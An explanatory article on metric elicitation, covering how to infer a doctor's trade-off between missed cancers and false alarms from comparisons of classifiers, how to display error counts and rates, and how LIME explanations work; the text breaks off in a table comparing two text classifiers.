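# Showing experts two classifiers to learn which errors they care about

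## Why ask an expert to compare two classifiers

A classifier is a rule that assigns each case to a class. In medicine, the cases are usually patients, and the classes might be "malignant" and "benign". A computer derives the rule from the records of earlier patients whose diagnoses doctors know. Nearly every such classifier misses some cancers and raises false alarms for some people who have none. The people who build it can reduce one kind of mistake by accepting more of the other, so somebody has to decide how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one missed cancer.

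A doctor is the natural person to ask about the errors of a medical classifier. Hiranandani (2021), in *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and Its Applications*, describes how a doctor has to weigh the side effects of treating a healthy patient against the deaths of sick patients who go untreated. The doctor can tell that missing a sick patient is worse, but the builder of the classifier needs a number, and it is much harder to say whether the miss is five times worse or fifty. Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, put the question to ten people. They all knew which error was worse, but none could say with full confidence by how much.

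Metric elicitation gets around this difficulty. The builder shows the doctor two classifiers, asks which is better, and works out the number from a series of such answers.

### Errors, rates and scores

In this invented example, two classifiers, A and B, each assess the same 100 patients, of whom 20 have a malignant tumour and 80 a benign one.

| | Malignant, flagged (true positives, TP) | Malignant, missed (false negatives, FN) | Benign, flagged (false positives, FP) | Benign, cleared (true negatives, TN) |
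|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 18 | 2 | 12 | 68 |
| Classifier B | 15 | 5 | 4 | 76 |

The four numbers in a row, written as shares of all patients, make up the classifier's confusion matrix. These shares are 0.18, 0.02, 0.12 and 0.68 for A. A rate, by contrast, is a share of the patients in one true class. Classifier A finds 18 of the 20 malignant tumours, a rate of 90%, and wrongly flags 12 of the 80 benign ones as malignant, a rate of 15%. The two rates for B are 75% and 5%.

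A performance metric is a formula that turns these numbers into one score, so choosing a metric means choosing an objective. The most familiar metric is accuracy, the share of patients whom the classifier gets right. It is 86% for A and 91% for B, so B is better by this measure. But A finds three more cancers than B, with eight more false alarms, and accuracy gives all eleven errors equal weight. Few doctors would consider a missed cancer and a false alarm equally bad.

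A metric that lets the two errors differ is the linear score

a0·TN + (1 − a0)·TP,

where a0, the trade-off weight, lies between 0 and 1. Two of the four entries are enough because the other two follow from them: 20 patients have cancer whatever the classifier does, so each additional true positive is one miss fewer, and the same goes for true negatives and false alarms. One weight is enough because doubling both weights doubles every score and leaves the ranking of classifiers as it was, which means that they can be scaled to add up to 1.

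A false alarm turns a patient from a true negative into a false positive and has weight a0. A miss turns a patient from a true positive into a false negative and has weight 1 − a0. The cost ratio, (1 − a0)/a0, is therefore the number of false alarms that the doctor treats as equal to one miss. At a0 = 0.5 the ratio is 1, and the score ranks classifiers as accuracy does. At a0 = 0.1 the ratio is 9.

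If a doctor looks at the table and prefers A, we can infer a bound on the cost ratio. A's score exceeds B's when 0.03·(1 − a0) is greater than 0.08·a0, that is, when the cost ratio is above 8/3, or about 2.7. The doctor has therefore shown, without naming a number, that they consider a miss more than 2.7 times as bad as a false alarm. A second pair of classifiers, with a different tradeoff between misses and false alarms, would narrow the range further.

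The weights in the linear score apply to shares of all patients, and they change if the score uses rates instead. With 20 malignant and 80 benign cases, a doctor with a cost ratio of 9 should give the true positive rate only 2.25 times the weight of the true negative rate, because one percentage point of the benign group is four times as many people as one percentage point of the malignant group. The ratios 9 and 2.25 describe the same preference, so a reported weight is of little use unless the report also names the quantities it multiplies.

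### Why the weight is also a threshold

Most classifiers of this sort compute the probability that a patient has cancer, then flag every patient whose probability reaches a threshold. The weight the doctor gives each kind of error determines what that threshold should be.

Consider a single patient whose probability of cancer is p. If the classifier flags the patient, the flag is right with probability p, and the expected contribution to the score is p·(1 − a0). If it clears the patient, the expected contribution is (1 − p)·a0. Flagging is the better choice when

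p·(1 − a0) ≥ (1 − p)·a0.

The term −p·a0 appears on both sides and cancels, leaving p ≥ a0. So the classifier with the best score flags exactly the patients whose probability is at least a0. A doctor who counts one miss as nine false alarms should want every patient with at least a 10% chance of cancer flagged, whereas maximizing accuracy would set the threshold at 50%.

The underlying principle predates metric elicitation. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, set out the rule that each case should get the class with the lowest expected cost given its probability. Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues (2019), in *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons*, reach the same threshold by considering all patients together. Raising the threshold slightly above some level t clears the patients whose probability of cancer is t, who were previously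 flagged. A share t of them have cancer, and clearing each one lowers the score by 1 − a0. The remaining share, 1 − t, are healthy, and clearing each one raises the score by a0. These gains and losses balance when t equals a0. Raising the threshold therefore improves the score until it reaches a0 and lowers it after that, so the score has a single peak.

As Ali and colleagues point out, weights and best thresholds then correspond one to one, so finding the doctor's metric and finding the doctor's preferred threshold are the same problem. One can therefore train a single model, vary its threshold, and ask the doctor to compare the results, rather than search through every conceivable classifier.

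Inferring a doctor's cost ratio from her preferred threshold requires two conditions. First, the model's probabilities must be right. Suppose a model overstates the risk and gives 20% for patients of whom only 10% have cancer. A doctor with a cost ratio of 9 will prefer a threshold of 20% on that model's scale, and anyone who infers the ratio from that threshold will conclude that it is 4. Second, there must be patients at every level of probability. If a hospital's test data contain nobody between 10% and 12%, all thresholds in that gap flag the same people, so no answer from the doctor can distinguish those thresholds.

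### The metric elicitation framework

Hiranandani and colleagues formalized the problem. They assume that the doctor judges classifiers by a metric, φ, that she cannot state. They call the person who answers the queries the "oracle". In a comparison query, she is shown two classifiers, h and h′, with confusion matrices C and C′, and says which she prefers. She picks h when φ(C) is greater than φ(C′). The goal is to estimate φ to within a chosen distance of the true metric, using as few queries as possible because an expert's time is expensive.

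The idea has a long history in economics, where researchers infer what people want from what they buy at posted prices. Classifiers have no prices and no observed purchases, so the standard methods do not apply directly. The expert's options are limited to the confusion matrices that some classifier can achieve. There is no point in offering the doctor a classifier that finds every cancer and raises no false alarms if no such classifier exists. Within the achievable set, Hiranandani and colleagues find the weight by a form of binary search, which halves the range of possible values at each round. Their framework also covers metrics that are ratios of two linear scores, such as the F-measure, but the linear score is the simplest case and most resembles a doctor's trade-off.

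Once the metric is known, the builder can rank existing classifiers by it and train future ones to maximise it without going back to the doctor.

Hiranandani and colleagues prove that their estimate stays close to the truth even if the oracle answers wrongly when the two classifiers score almost the same. When the scores differ clearly, they assume that she always answers correctly. That assumption is stronger for a tired physician than for a computer program, and in their experiments a program gave the answers, using a metric that the researchers had written into it. The experiments show that the arithmetic works if people hold a stable metric, but only sessions with people can show whether they do.

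### Why comparisons and not scores

Hiranandani and colleagues ask the doctor to compare two classifiers rather than mark each out of ten because, they argue, people are often inaccurate when they state absolute preferences. They cite *Active Learning from Relative Queries*, by Qian, Wang and colleagues, but that paper supports the claim less than the citation suggests, since it is about labelling images. In one of its examples, a layperson may be unable to name the class of a galaxy in a photograph but can easily judge which of two other galaxies looks more like it. A learning method that used such comparisons did about as well as one that asked for the labels themselves. This shows that a relative question can be easier than an absolute one and still be informative, but nobody in the study scored a classifier, so it does not show that people do this badly.

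A better argument for comparisons, which needs no experiment, is that doctors have no fixed scale for giving marks out of ten. The same classifier may get an 8 in the morning and a 7 after lunch, and the gap between 6 and 7 may not equal the gap between 8 and 9. In a comparison, the doctor only has to say which classifier is better, and stretching the scale doesn't change that. The disadvantage is that each answer gives very little information. In the example above, the choice of A showed that the cost ratio exceeds 2.7, but not whether it is 3 or 300. Comparisons are therefore worth asking for only if somebody chooses the pairs carefully.

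### When two classifiers are more than two sets of errors

The method depends on the assumption that asking the doctor which of two classifiers she prefers is the same as asking which of two confusion matrices she prefers. This is true by definition within the framework, because the hidden metric depends only on the confusion matrix. For a real doctor, it is true only if the confusion matrix is all she cares about when comparing classifiers.

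Hiranandani and colleagues acknowledge this limit in a footnote, where they set aside metrics that depend on how complex or interpretable a model is. *Cost and Reward Infused Metric Elicitation* (Bhateja, Hashmi and colleagues, 2025) discusses other things that a confusion matrix omits. A hospital may prefer a less accurate classifier because it is cheaper to run, or a faster one because patients are waiting for the result. It may also care whether the classifier works equally well for different groups of patients, which a single matrix for all patients doesn't show. Two classifiers with the same confusion matrix may also make different errors. If each misses five cancers out of 20, but one misses slow-growing tumours and the other aggressive ones, a doctor would prefer the first.

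When the assumption fails, the answers don't show it. Suppose the doctor chooses B over A because B's explanations are better. The calculation doesn't include explanations, so it treats her choice as a judgement about errors and gives the result that, for her, a miss is worth less than 2.7 false alarms. The resulting metric looks as precise as a correct one, but a classifier trained to maximise it would miss cancers the doctor wanted it to find.

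One remedy is to add the missing factors to the metric. Bhateja and colleagues add a weighted term for each cost or benefit, such as the price of running the model, and find each weight by trading that factor against accuracy. This works only where a real trade-off exists. If the cheaper model were always more accurate too, a doctor's choices between models could not reveal how much money the doctor would give up for accuracy. The method also requires more queries, and few doctors would answer the 120 it took with two classes and two added factors. As in the original experiments, a program supplied the answers.

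### Ways of putting the question

The other remedy is to consider what the expert sees. Hiranandani lists three ways to pose a comparison query, and notes that an expert, a group of experts or an entire population of users may answer it.

Internet companies commonly run A/B tests, in which they give classifier A to one group of users and classifier B to another, and treat the one with higher engagement as preferred. Each user sees the output of only one classifier, so no user compares the two, and the company infers the preference from the pooled behaviour of each group. That behaviour shows what users respond to, which can differ from what an expert would choose after weighing the harm of each error.

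A single expert can instead look at explanations, which show the words, image regions or other input features that a method identifies as having driven a prediction. Explanations give her a closer view of the classifier at work, but they also encourage her to judge its reasons as well as its errors, which the equivalence assumption rules out.

One can also show the expert a few selected cases of real patients, with the true diagnosis and each classifier's prediction, and ask which classifier did better on them. Lopes de Souza, Destercke and Imoussaten (2026), in *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?*, argue for this form because abstract matrices can describe unrealistic situations and because people without training in classification may find proportions hard to compare. They study classifiers that can give several classes as an answer when unsure, and they have not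 yet tried the procedure on people. The main objection, which comes from their own analysis, is that the choice of cases can decide which classifier the expert picks. If the expert sees only cases that a single-answer classifier gets right, that classifier always wins. If the expert instead sees cases where it is wrong and the cautious classifier includes the true class among its answers, the cautious one wins.

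The remaining form on Hiranandani's list is a display of the rates. Together with the number of sick and healthy patients, the rates contain the same information as the confusion matrix. A doctor who sees only these figures cannot be swayed by speed, price or a persuasive explanation, so the equivalence holds by construction if she reads the figures correctly.

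## Showing two classifiers as error counts and rates

The error figures that medical papers report most often are sensitivity, the share of sick patients a test finds, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. Whiting and Davenport (2018), in *Understanding test accuracy research*, note that health professionals and the public understand both poorly. Whoever prepares a session with an expert must therefore decide which quantities to show, out of how many patients, under which labels and in which chart, and these decisions can change which of two classifiers looks better.

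### Counts or rates

In the earlier example of classifiers A and B, 20 of every 100 patients had cancer, as might happen in a clinic that sees only people with a suspicious lump. Now suppose a hospital uses the two classifiers to screen 10,000 women, 100 of whom have cancer, and the classifiers' error rates stay the same.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found | 90% | 75% | 15 points |
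| Share of healthy women flagged | 15% | 5% | 10 points |
| Cancers found | 90 | 75 | 15 women |
| Cancers missed | 10 | 25 | 15 women |
| False alarms | 1,485 | 495 | 990 women |
| Share of flagged women who have cancer | 5.7% | 13.2% | 7.5 points |

A doctor who looks only at the first two rows sees a gain of 15 points against a loss of 10, and may well choose A. The counts show that A finds 15 more cancers but raises 990 more false alarms, or 66 for each extra cancer it finds. In the clinic, the ratio was 2.7. A doctor who considers one miss as bad as nine false alarms should therefore prefer A in the clinic and B for screening. To work this out from rates alone, she has to take into account how rare the cancer is and do the multiplication in her head.

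The last row is also a rate, but its denominator is the number of women flagged. On this measure, B looks more than twice as good as A. Such low values are normal when a disease is rare. In the mammography example in *Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case*, 80 women with cancer and 950 without it have a positive mammogram, so only 7.8% of women with a positive result have cancer.

People easily confuse these denominators. Beauxis-Aussalet, van Doorn and Hardman (2019), in *Supporting End-User Understanding of Classification Errors*, watched 18 people use different displays of classification errors. Those who saw rates had trouble with the formulas, and all but one reread the definitions many times. Some read the rates as numbers of errors. The term "true positive rate" misled others, because "positive" there refers to the prediction while the denominator is the number of people who really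 have the disease.

Counts can also mislead if they come straight from the test data. Researchers often test a classifier on data with a far higher proportion of cancers than a screening programme would see, so the counts have to be recalculated for the population in which the hospital will use it. This assumes that the error rates will be the same in that population, and they may not be, for example if tumours found in screening are smaller and harder to recognise. Recalculating can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. If A found 18 of 20 tumours in the test and B found 15, they differed by three patients, but the table above shows a difference of 15. The display should therefore state how many real patients the figures are based on.

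### Out of how many people

Psychologists who study risk communication call a statement such as "80 out of 100 women with cancer have a positive mammogram" a natural frequency. In their usual experiment, participants learn how common a disease is, how often a test detects it and how often the test raises a false alarm, then work out what share of people with a positive result have the disease. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) cites a meta-analysis in which 4% of participants answered correctly when the figures were probabilities and 24% when they were natural frequencies. In *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, natural frequencies raised the share of correct answers among medical students from 7% to 45%. In *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in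 Bayesian reasoning*, adding a tree diagram raised the share from 6% to 22% for probabilities and from 42% to 60% for natural frequencies.

Even so, three quarters of the people in the meta-analysis failed with natural frequencies. Weber and colleagues found that many people who fail translate the frequencies back into probabilities before they calculate. *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, a preregistered crossover trial from 2025, supports natural frequencies for explaining a single test but not for every purpose, because odds and likelihood ratios worked better for several tests in sequence. *Beyond Fracture Probability*, a 2026 article on fracture risk, is less cautious and describes natural frequencies as consistently easier to understand than percentages.

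These experiments measure a calculation that a doctor comparing two classifiers does not have to make. Interviews with health decision makers in *A qualitative study into the difficulties experienced by healthcare decision makers* come closer to her task. One participant admitted to getting "muddled up" between sensitivity and specificity, but understood at once after reading what two cut-offs of a test would mean for 100 patients, eight of whom had the disease. The lower cut-off would miss two patients and lead to 17 unnecessary treatments, while the higher one would miss three and lead to five. Choosing between them is in effect answering a comparison query, and anyone who prefers the lower cut-off treats one more missed patient as worse than 12 more unnecessary treatments.

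The number 12, however, depends heavily on rounding. If "two missed" is rounded from 1.6 and "three missed" from 3.4, the lower cut-off adds fewer than seven unnecessary treatments for each miss avoided. If the true figures were 2.4 and 2.6, it would add 60. Neither the participant nor the person computing the weight can tell from the rounded numbers which case applies.

Rounding distorts the comparison more when the disease is rarer. In the screening example, one woman in 100 has cancer, so for every 100 women screened, A finds an average of 0.9 cancers and B finds 0.75. Both round to one, so a display out of 100 would show the classifiers finding the same number of cancers, with A raising ten more false alarms. Every sensible doctor would choose B, and her choice would reveal nothing about how she weighs missed cancers against false alarms. B's count is still fractional out of 1,000, at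 7.5 cancers found, but out of 10,000 the classifiers differ by a whole number of women in every row.

Larger totals are harder to picture. An icon array, which shows every person as a small figure and highlights those affected, typically has 100 figures, and 10,000 would be too many to take in. A reasonable rule is to use the smallest total at which the two classifiers differ by several whole people on each kind of error, and to keep it for the whole session. Ali and colleagues' interface shows results out of 100, which suits patients among whom cancer is common but would not suit screening.

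### Labels and charts

Shen, Jin and colleagues (2020) ran the most detailed test of how laypeople read a confusion matrix, in *Designing Alternative Representations of Confusion Matrices to Support Non-Expert Public Understanding*. Their example was an algorithm that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, and they used public records from Broward County, Florida. They first interviewed seven people from non-technical fields who had never seen a confusion matrix, then surveyed 102 people online.

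The vocabulary caused the most trouble. All seven interviewees and 98% of survey participants had difficulty with terms such as "false positive". One interviewee did not know whether "positive" meant that the algorithm had labelled a defendant high risk or that the defendant had reoffended. Four interviewees and 54% of survey participants did not know whether to read the table from what defendants did to what the algorithm predicted or the other way round. Four interviewees and 45% of survey participants mixed up the layers, for example by counting all the positives when asked about the true positives. Only one interviewee and about 10% of survey participants had trouble comparing the quantities.

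Shen and colleagues then held a design workshop and settled on four alternatives. One kept the table but replaced the technical terms with descriptions such as "labelled high risk" and "reoffended". The other three also used these plain labels but replaced the table with a tree diagram that separated the layers, a flow chart that showed the direction of reading, or a bar chart that showed the quantities as lengths.

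Shen and colleagues tested these four designs and the standard matrix on 483 people, each of whom saw one design and answered 11 questions. Four comprehension questions asked for a single number, such as how many defendants in a group the algorithm had labelled high risk although they did not reoffend. Four comparison questions asked which of two groups had more of some kind of case, or what percentage of one group fell into a category. Three simulation questions were about a new defendant, for example how likely someone who will not reoffend is to be labelled high risk. The average numbers of correct answers below are calculated from the baselines and differences that Shen and colleagues report.

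| Design | Comprehension (of 4) | Comparison (of 4) | Simulation (of 3) | Total (of 11) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard matrix | 2.75 | 2.63 | 1.27 | 6.65 |
| Matrix with plain labels | 3.58 | 2.86 | 1.74 | 8.18 |
| Tree diagram, plain labels | 3.51 | 2.89 | 1.80 | 8.20 |
| Bar chart, plain labels | 3.44 | 3.11 | 2.02 | 8.57 |
| Flow chart, plain labels | 3.68 | 3.16 | 2.07 | 8.91 |

Plain labels alone raised scores by about one and a half correct answers, which is a large and statistically clear gain. The flow chart added another 0.73. The bar chart did significantly better than the plainly labelled table only on the simulation questions, and the tree did no better than that table. The evidence for the charts is much weaker than the evidence for the labels, so rewriting the labels is the better choice for a designer with time for only one improvement. The flow chart's advantage is significant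 at the 5% level but not at the 1% level, in an analysis that made a dozen such comparisons, and the flow and bar charts did not differ significantly from each other.

Even with the flow chart, people answered only about two of the three simulation questions correctly. Those questions ask for a rate within one true class, so people who see counts do not reliably work out the rates. Printing both, with the counts first, is safer. Participants in Ali and colleagues' study also asked for rates next to the counts.

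The test is a limited guide to metric elicitation. The participants were online workers with no knowledge of confusion matrices, and the two matrices they compared described two groups of defendants under a single algorithm. Every question had a right answer, and participants never had to say which of two classifiers was better. We can therefore learn from the experiment which displays people read correctly, which is necessary for a sound preference but does not guarantee one. Hiranandani later combined the flow chart and the bar chart for comparison queries, adding a way to zoom in and totals for each true class and each prediction.

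Zooming matters because bars work badly for rare diseases. If a designer draws A's 1,485 false alarms as a bar 10 centimetres long, the bar for A's 10 missed cancers is 0.7 millimetres long and the bar for B's 25 is 1.7 millimetres. A second scale for the missed cancers would make their bars visible, but then equal lengths would no longer mean equal numbers of women. Printed numbers avoid this problem, and printing the difference would also help: "A finds 15 more cancers and raises 990 more false alarms." None of the designs that Shen and colleagues tested shows this difference.

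The number of healthy people whom a classifier correctly clears is even larger. In *Visualization of Confusion Matrix for Non-Expert Users*, Beauxis-Aussalet and Hardman propose leaving this number out, arguing that a large number of true negatives can hide serious errors. In the screening example, a classifier that flags nobody is 99% accurate. Omitting the true negatives loses no information if both classifiers assess the same patients, since the number of false alarms already determines the number of true negatives.

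Beauxis-Aussalet and colleagues built this idea into a bar chart called Classee, though their version for two classes also shows the true negatives. They compared it with a table of counts and a curve of rates. Their 18 participants were machine learning experts, people with mathematical training and people with neither background, and only two people from each group saw each display. The experts and mathematically trained participants made almost no mistakes with two classes, whichever display they used, but were more confident with the bars than with the curve. Participants with neither background made more mistakes, and those who used the table were too confident in their wrong answers. The researchers were testing their own design, and they say the sample is too small for general conclusions.

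A few factual questions before the session are a better check of a display than asking people whether they find it clear, because confidence and correctness can differ. Shen and colleagues' flow chart improved people's answers, but they did not rate it as easier to understand than the table. In *Improving patient understanding of prenatal screening tests*, almost 30% of people shown frequencies interpreted them correctly, compared with almost nobody shown percentages, yet the two groups rated the information as equally useful.

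### Many classes and several groups

A classifier can mistake each class for any of the others, so there are two kinds of error with two classes, 12 with four and 90 with ten. An expert comparing two classifiers with ten classes would therefore have 180 error counts to look at.

The common remedy is to treat each class in turn as the positive one and lump the others together, so that each class has only its own hits, misses and false alarms. But a reader who adds up the errors across classes then counts each one twice. In an example from Beauxis-Aussalet and Hardman, nine barracudas that a classifier labelled as clown fish count both as nine missed barracudas and as nine false clown fish. The summary also hides which classes the classifier confuses. A dermatologist would be far more worried about a melanoma labelled as a harmless mole than about one labelled as another cancer, but both count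 only as missed melanomas.

Classee keeps part of this information by splitting each bar to show the two classes that account for most of the confusion and merging the rest. In the small study, participants chose between two classifiers, either for one class of interest or for all classes together, and judged whether a classifier would over- or underestimate the size of a class. People who used the bars made few mistakes once they had got used to the chart, while those who used the table or the curve continued to make many. *Neo* (2021) generalises the confusion matrix to data with classes within classes or several labels for each case.

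Splitting the population into groups also adds numbers, because each group has its own matrix, and comparing counts between groups can mislead. Suppose a classifier raises 400 false alarms among 8,000 healthy people in one group and 400 among 2,000 in another. The counts are equal, but the false alarm rate is 5% in the first group and 20% in the second. An expert needs rates to compare groups of different sizes, but she needs counts to weigh misses against false alarms in the whole population.

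Even with two classes and two groups, an expert comparing two classifiers has to consider 16 numbers, eight of which measure errors. The designer can reduce these to a single measure of disparity between the groups, but in doing so decides what fairness means before the expert has given any feedback. *Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond* (2020) extends methods for inferring weights to cover such measures.

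### Tools that display and tools that infer

Interactive tools let the expert look at a few numbers at a time. Squares shows how a classifier with many classes performs and lets the user go from the totals to the individual cases behind them. Boxer (Gleicher et al., 2020) compares several classifiers on the same data. A user can select the cases that one classifier got right and another got wrong, combine this selection with others, such as all patients over 60, and compare the classifiers on the resulting cases. In Google's What-If Tool, a user can move the threshold, compare two models and see how the errors change for different groups.

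All three display information and leave the judgement to the user. After an hour with Boxer, a doctor may have a firm opinion about which classifier is better, but the program does not calculate from her clicks how many false alarms she would accept to avoid a miss. The What-If Tool can find the best threshold for a given cost ratio, but the user has to enter that ratio, the number the doctor could not give.

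ManiMatrix, by Kapoor and colleagues (2010), is closer to elicitation. The user points to a cell of the confusion matrix and asks for fewer errors of that kind. The program looks for error costs that would move the matrix in that direction, reclassifies the cases and shows the new matrix. The user repeats this until she is satisfied, and so arrives at a set of costs without naming any. But many sets of costs can produce the same matrix, so hers is only one of those that fit her wishes.

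Someone who needs a metric at the end of the session needs a tool that records the expert's choices between real alternatives and computes a weight from them. Display tools are still useful beforehand, because they let the expert get to know the classifiers and find errors that aren't visible in the totals.

### Showing the whole trade-off curve

One can also show the expert every trade-off that a model can achieve, rather than a pair, and let her pick one. *Keeping Designers in the Loop* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) presents such an interface for predicting reoffending. A slider moves the threshold, which trades false positives for false negatives. A second control is a curve of models that differ in total errors and in disparity, which is the gap between two groups in false positives or in false negatives, whichever is larger. Every model on the curve is Pareto-optimal, meaning that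 no other model is better on one of these two measures without being worse on the other. In the paper's example, total errors rise from 1,253 to 1,651 as the disparity between Black and white defendants falls from 158 to 21, which is about three additional errors for each point of disparity removed.

Yu and colleagues measured disparity in counts because counts are easier to explain. Using counts was less risky than usual because they had selected 1,500 defendants from each group. In most real populations the groups differ in size, so the curve would need rates.

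They tested the interface on 286 online participants, some of whom saw the results as a matrix of dots, some as text, and some not at all. On two questions about trade-offs, the average score was 37% without the interface, 56% with the dots and 66% with the text. The difference between the dots and the text was not significant, so the study gives no evidence that the graphics were worth the effort. People's ratings of their own understanding hardly differed between the three groups, which is another sign that such ratings are a poor measure of understanding. Six experts in criminal justice answered all the questions correctly in interviews, but they too were divided over the dots and the text.

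The participants' choices varied widely. On the slider, 29% chose the model in the middle, which also had the fewest errors in total. On the curve, 22% chose the lowest possible disparity and 17% the fewest errors. Those who chose the middle may have considered the two errors equally bad, or they may have chosen it because it looked like a fair compromise, and the design gives no way to tell which. Using the interface led 22% of participants to trust the predictions more and 25% to trust them less.

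Zhang, Bellamy and Varshney (2020), in *Joint Optimization of AI Fairness and Utility*, add a step that turns a judgement into weights. In their example, a fictional policy maker has to set a bank's lending thresholds for people under 26 and for older people. She cares about the bank's profit, the gap between the two age groups in the share who get a loan, and the gap in their error rates. The program samples 10,000 pairs of thresholds, drops about half of them for breaking a legal guideline on equal treatment, and plots the three quantities for the rest.

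We can check one of these plots against the threshold rule. A bad loan costs the bank $10,000 and a good one earns it $2,000, so lending pays only if the probability of repayment exceeds five sixths, or 83%. In the plot, profit is indeed positive only when both thresholds are above 80%. But when Zhang and colleagues put most of the weight on profit, the best thresholds they found were 95% and 93%. The model's repayment probabilities may be too high, or the test set of 200 people may be too small to locate the best threshold. Either problem would distort a cost ratio inferred from the bank's preferred threshold.

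Zhang and colleagues obtain the weights by asking the policy maker to compare the goals themselves, rather than classifiers, on a scale from one to nine. For example, she rates how much more important $100 of profit per applicant is than a reduction of 0.1 in the gap between the groups. The program calculates the weights from three such ratings, using a standard technique called the Analytic Hierarchy Process. If she rates profit and equal lending as equally important, and each as twice as important as equal error rates, the weights are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The program also checks that the ratings are consistent. If she rates profit as nine times as important as equal lending and twice as important as equal error rates, but also rates equal lending above equal error rates, the program has her redo the ratings.

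The check is useful, but experts still have to answer "how many times more important?", the question they find hard. The scale is also too short for many medical decisions, because it ends at nine. A doctor who prefers A for screening considers a miss more than 66 times as bad as a false alarm. Zhang and colleagues did not test the method on users. They expected such ratings to be difficult and suggested comparing pairs of options as a more reliable, if longer, alternative.

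Each answer gives more information when a doctor picks a point on a curve than when she chooses between two classifiers. If the model's probabilities are right, the point she picks gives her cost ratio rather than just a bound on it. The curve also shows her which trade-offs between errors are possible, so she won't think that two mediocre classifiers are the only options.

But a single choice on a curve can't be checked for consistency, so nobody can tell whether the doctor meant it or let go of the slider at a convenient place. If she chooses an end of the curve, her choice gives only a limit on how heavily she weighs one error against the other, just as with a pair. A curve is also harder to read, particularly in its usual form, the ROC curve, which plots the share of sick people found against the share of healthy people flagged. In Beauxis-Aussalet and colleagues' study, only participants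 trained in machine learning or mathematics were comfortable reading it visually. The ROC curve also leaves out how many people are sick, so a doctor who picks a point on it has the same problem as one who sees only the first two rows of the screening table. Three or more quantities can't be shown as a simple curve, but a pair can still be shown as two short columns of numbers.

More recent proposals still favour showing the whole range. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) lets stakeholders adjust the weights of eight fairness measures and charts the resulting trade-offs, but leaves studies of how people interpret the charts to future work. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) proposes showing stakeholders the achievable trade-offs before they choose among them. It also argues that the axes should measure the consequences of decisions, because equal error rates do not guarantee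 equal outcomes. For a doctor, an axis might show unnecessary biopsies instead of "false alarms".

A session can combine the two approaches. The doctor first explores the curve, with counts on both axes, and marks the point she prefers. She then compares pairs of classifiers from either side of that point, without seeing the curve. If she marked a threshold of 10%, she should prefer it to thresholds of 5% and 20%. If she does not, the point she marked did not reliably reflect her trade-off.

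## Showing what drives each classifier's predictions

Error counts show how well a classifier did on the patients in a test set, but not why. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) cites a neural network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner that took the image. Such a network can make few errors at one hospital and fail at another that uses its scanners differently. A doctor who sees only the first hospital's error counts has no reason to reject the network, but she might if she could see what its predictions depend on.

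Explanations highlight the features behind a prediction and are meant to show the expert what drives each classifier's predictions. They also give her reasons to prefer one classifier that are unrelated to its errors, and these reasons can distort a trade-off weight computed from her choices.

### How LIME explains a single prediction

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a method called LIME, which needs only a classifier's outputs and therefore works on any classifier. In an invented example, a classifier reads a note containing the words "cough", "smoker" and "weight loss" and gives the patient an 80% probability of lung cancer. LIME explains this prediction in four steps:

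1. It makes thousands of altered copies of the note, deleting a random selection of words from each.
2. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the probability. Suppose this is 50% without "weight loss", 60% without "smoker" and 75% without "cough".
3. It gives each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original note and σ sets how fast the weight falls. Copies that have lost only a word or two count most.
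4. It fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from the presence or absence of at most K words. The fit minimises the squared differences between the two models' outputs, multiplied by the weights from step 3.

If the effects of the three words add up, the linear model in the example starts at 25% and adds 30 points for "weight loss", 20 for "smoker" and 5 for "cough". The doctor sees these words highlighted in the note, with their weights beside them. A word that counts against the prediction has a negative weight. For images, LIME greys out patches of similar pixels instead of deleting words.

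The linear model describes the classifier only for inputs similar to this note, and the same word may matter much less in another note. The description can fail even for similar inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that no set of image patches can explain why a classifier labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro", because the tone is everywhere in the image. A linear model also fits badly if the classifier's output depends on complicated combinations of words.

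To check how faithful LIME's explanations are, Ribeiro and colleagues trained classifiers that used at most ten features for any prediction, so the correct explanation was known. LIME recovered more than 90% of those features on average. The test was favourable to LIME because a short list of words can completely describe a simple classifier but only approximate a large neural network.

### Choosing which cases to explain

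A doctor has time for perhaps six or ten explanations, so someone has to choose which cases she sees. Ribeiro and colleagues propose submodular pick, a procedure that looks for a small set of cases whose explanations together show as many of the important features as possible.

The procedure first explains every case and puts the results in a table with one row per case and one column per word. Each cell holds the absolute value of the word's weight in that case. The importance of a word is the square root of the sum of its column, so a word that helps explain many cases ranks above one that matters in a single case. The coverage of a set of cases is the total importance of the words that appear in at least one of their explanations. Starting from an empty set, the procedure keeps adding the case that increases coverage most until it reaches the number the doctor is willing to read.

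Suppose "posting" and "host" explain cases 1 and 2, "church" explains case 3, and all weights are 1. "Posting" and "host" each have an importance of √2, or about 1.41, and "church" has an importance of 1. If the doctor will look at two cases, the procedure picks case 1 first, for a coverage of 2.83. Case 2 would then add nothing, because the doctor has already seen both of its words, so the procedure picks case 3 next. Adding cases one at a time doesn't always find the best set, but it reaches at least 63% of the best possible coverage.

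The selected cases represent the classifier's features, not its errors, so a doctor can't reliably judge error rates from them. A classifier that is wrong on two of the six cases shown may be wrong on 2% of all patients or on 40%.

### Two text classifiers with misleading test scores

Ribeiro and colleagues then asked people to choose between two classifiers that labeled texts as being about Christianity or atheism. The training data were messages from internet newsgroups, which contained cues unrelated to either subject. The word "Posting", for example, appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The researchers trained one classifier on the original messages and the other after removing by hand many of the features that would not carry over to other texts. To test both classifiers on texts from outside the newsgroups, they collected 819 web pages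 on each subject.

| Classifier | Accuracy on held-out newsgroup messages | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original training data | 94.0% | 57.3% |
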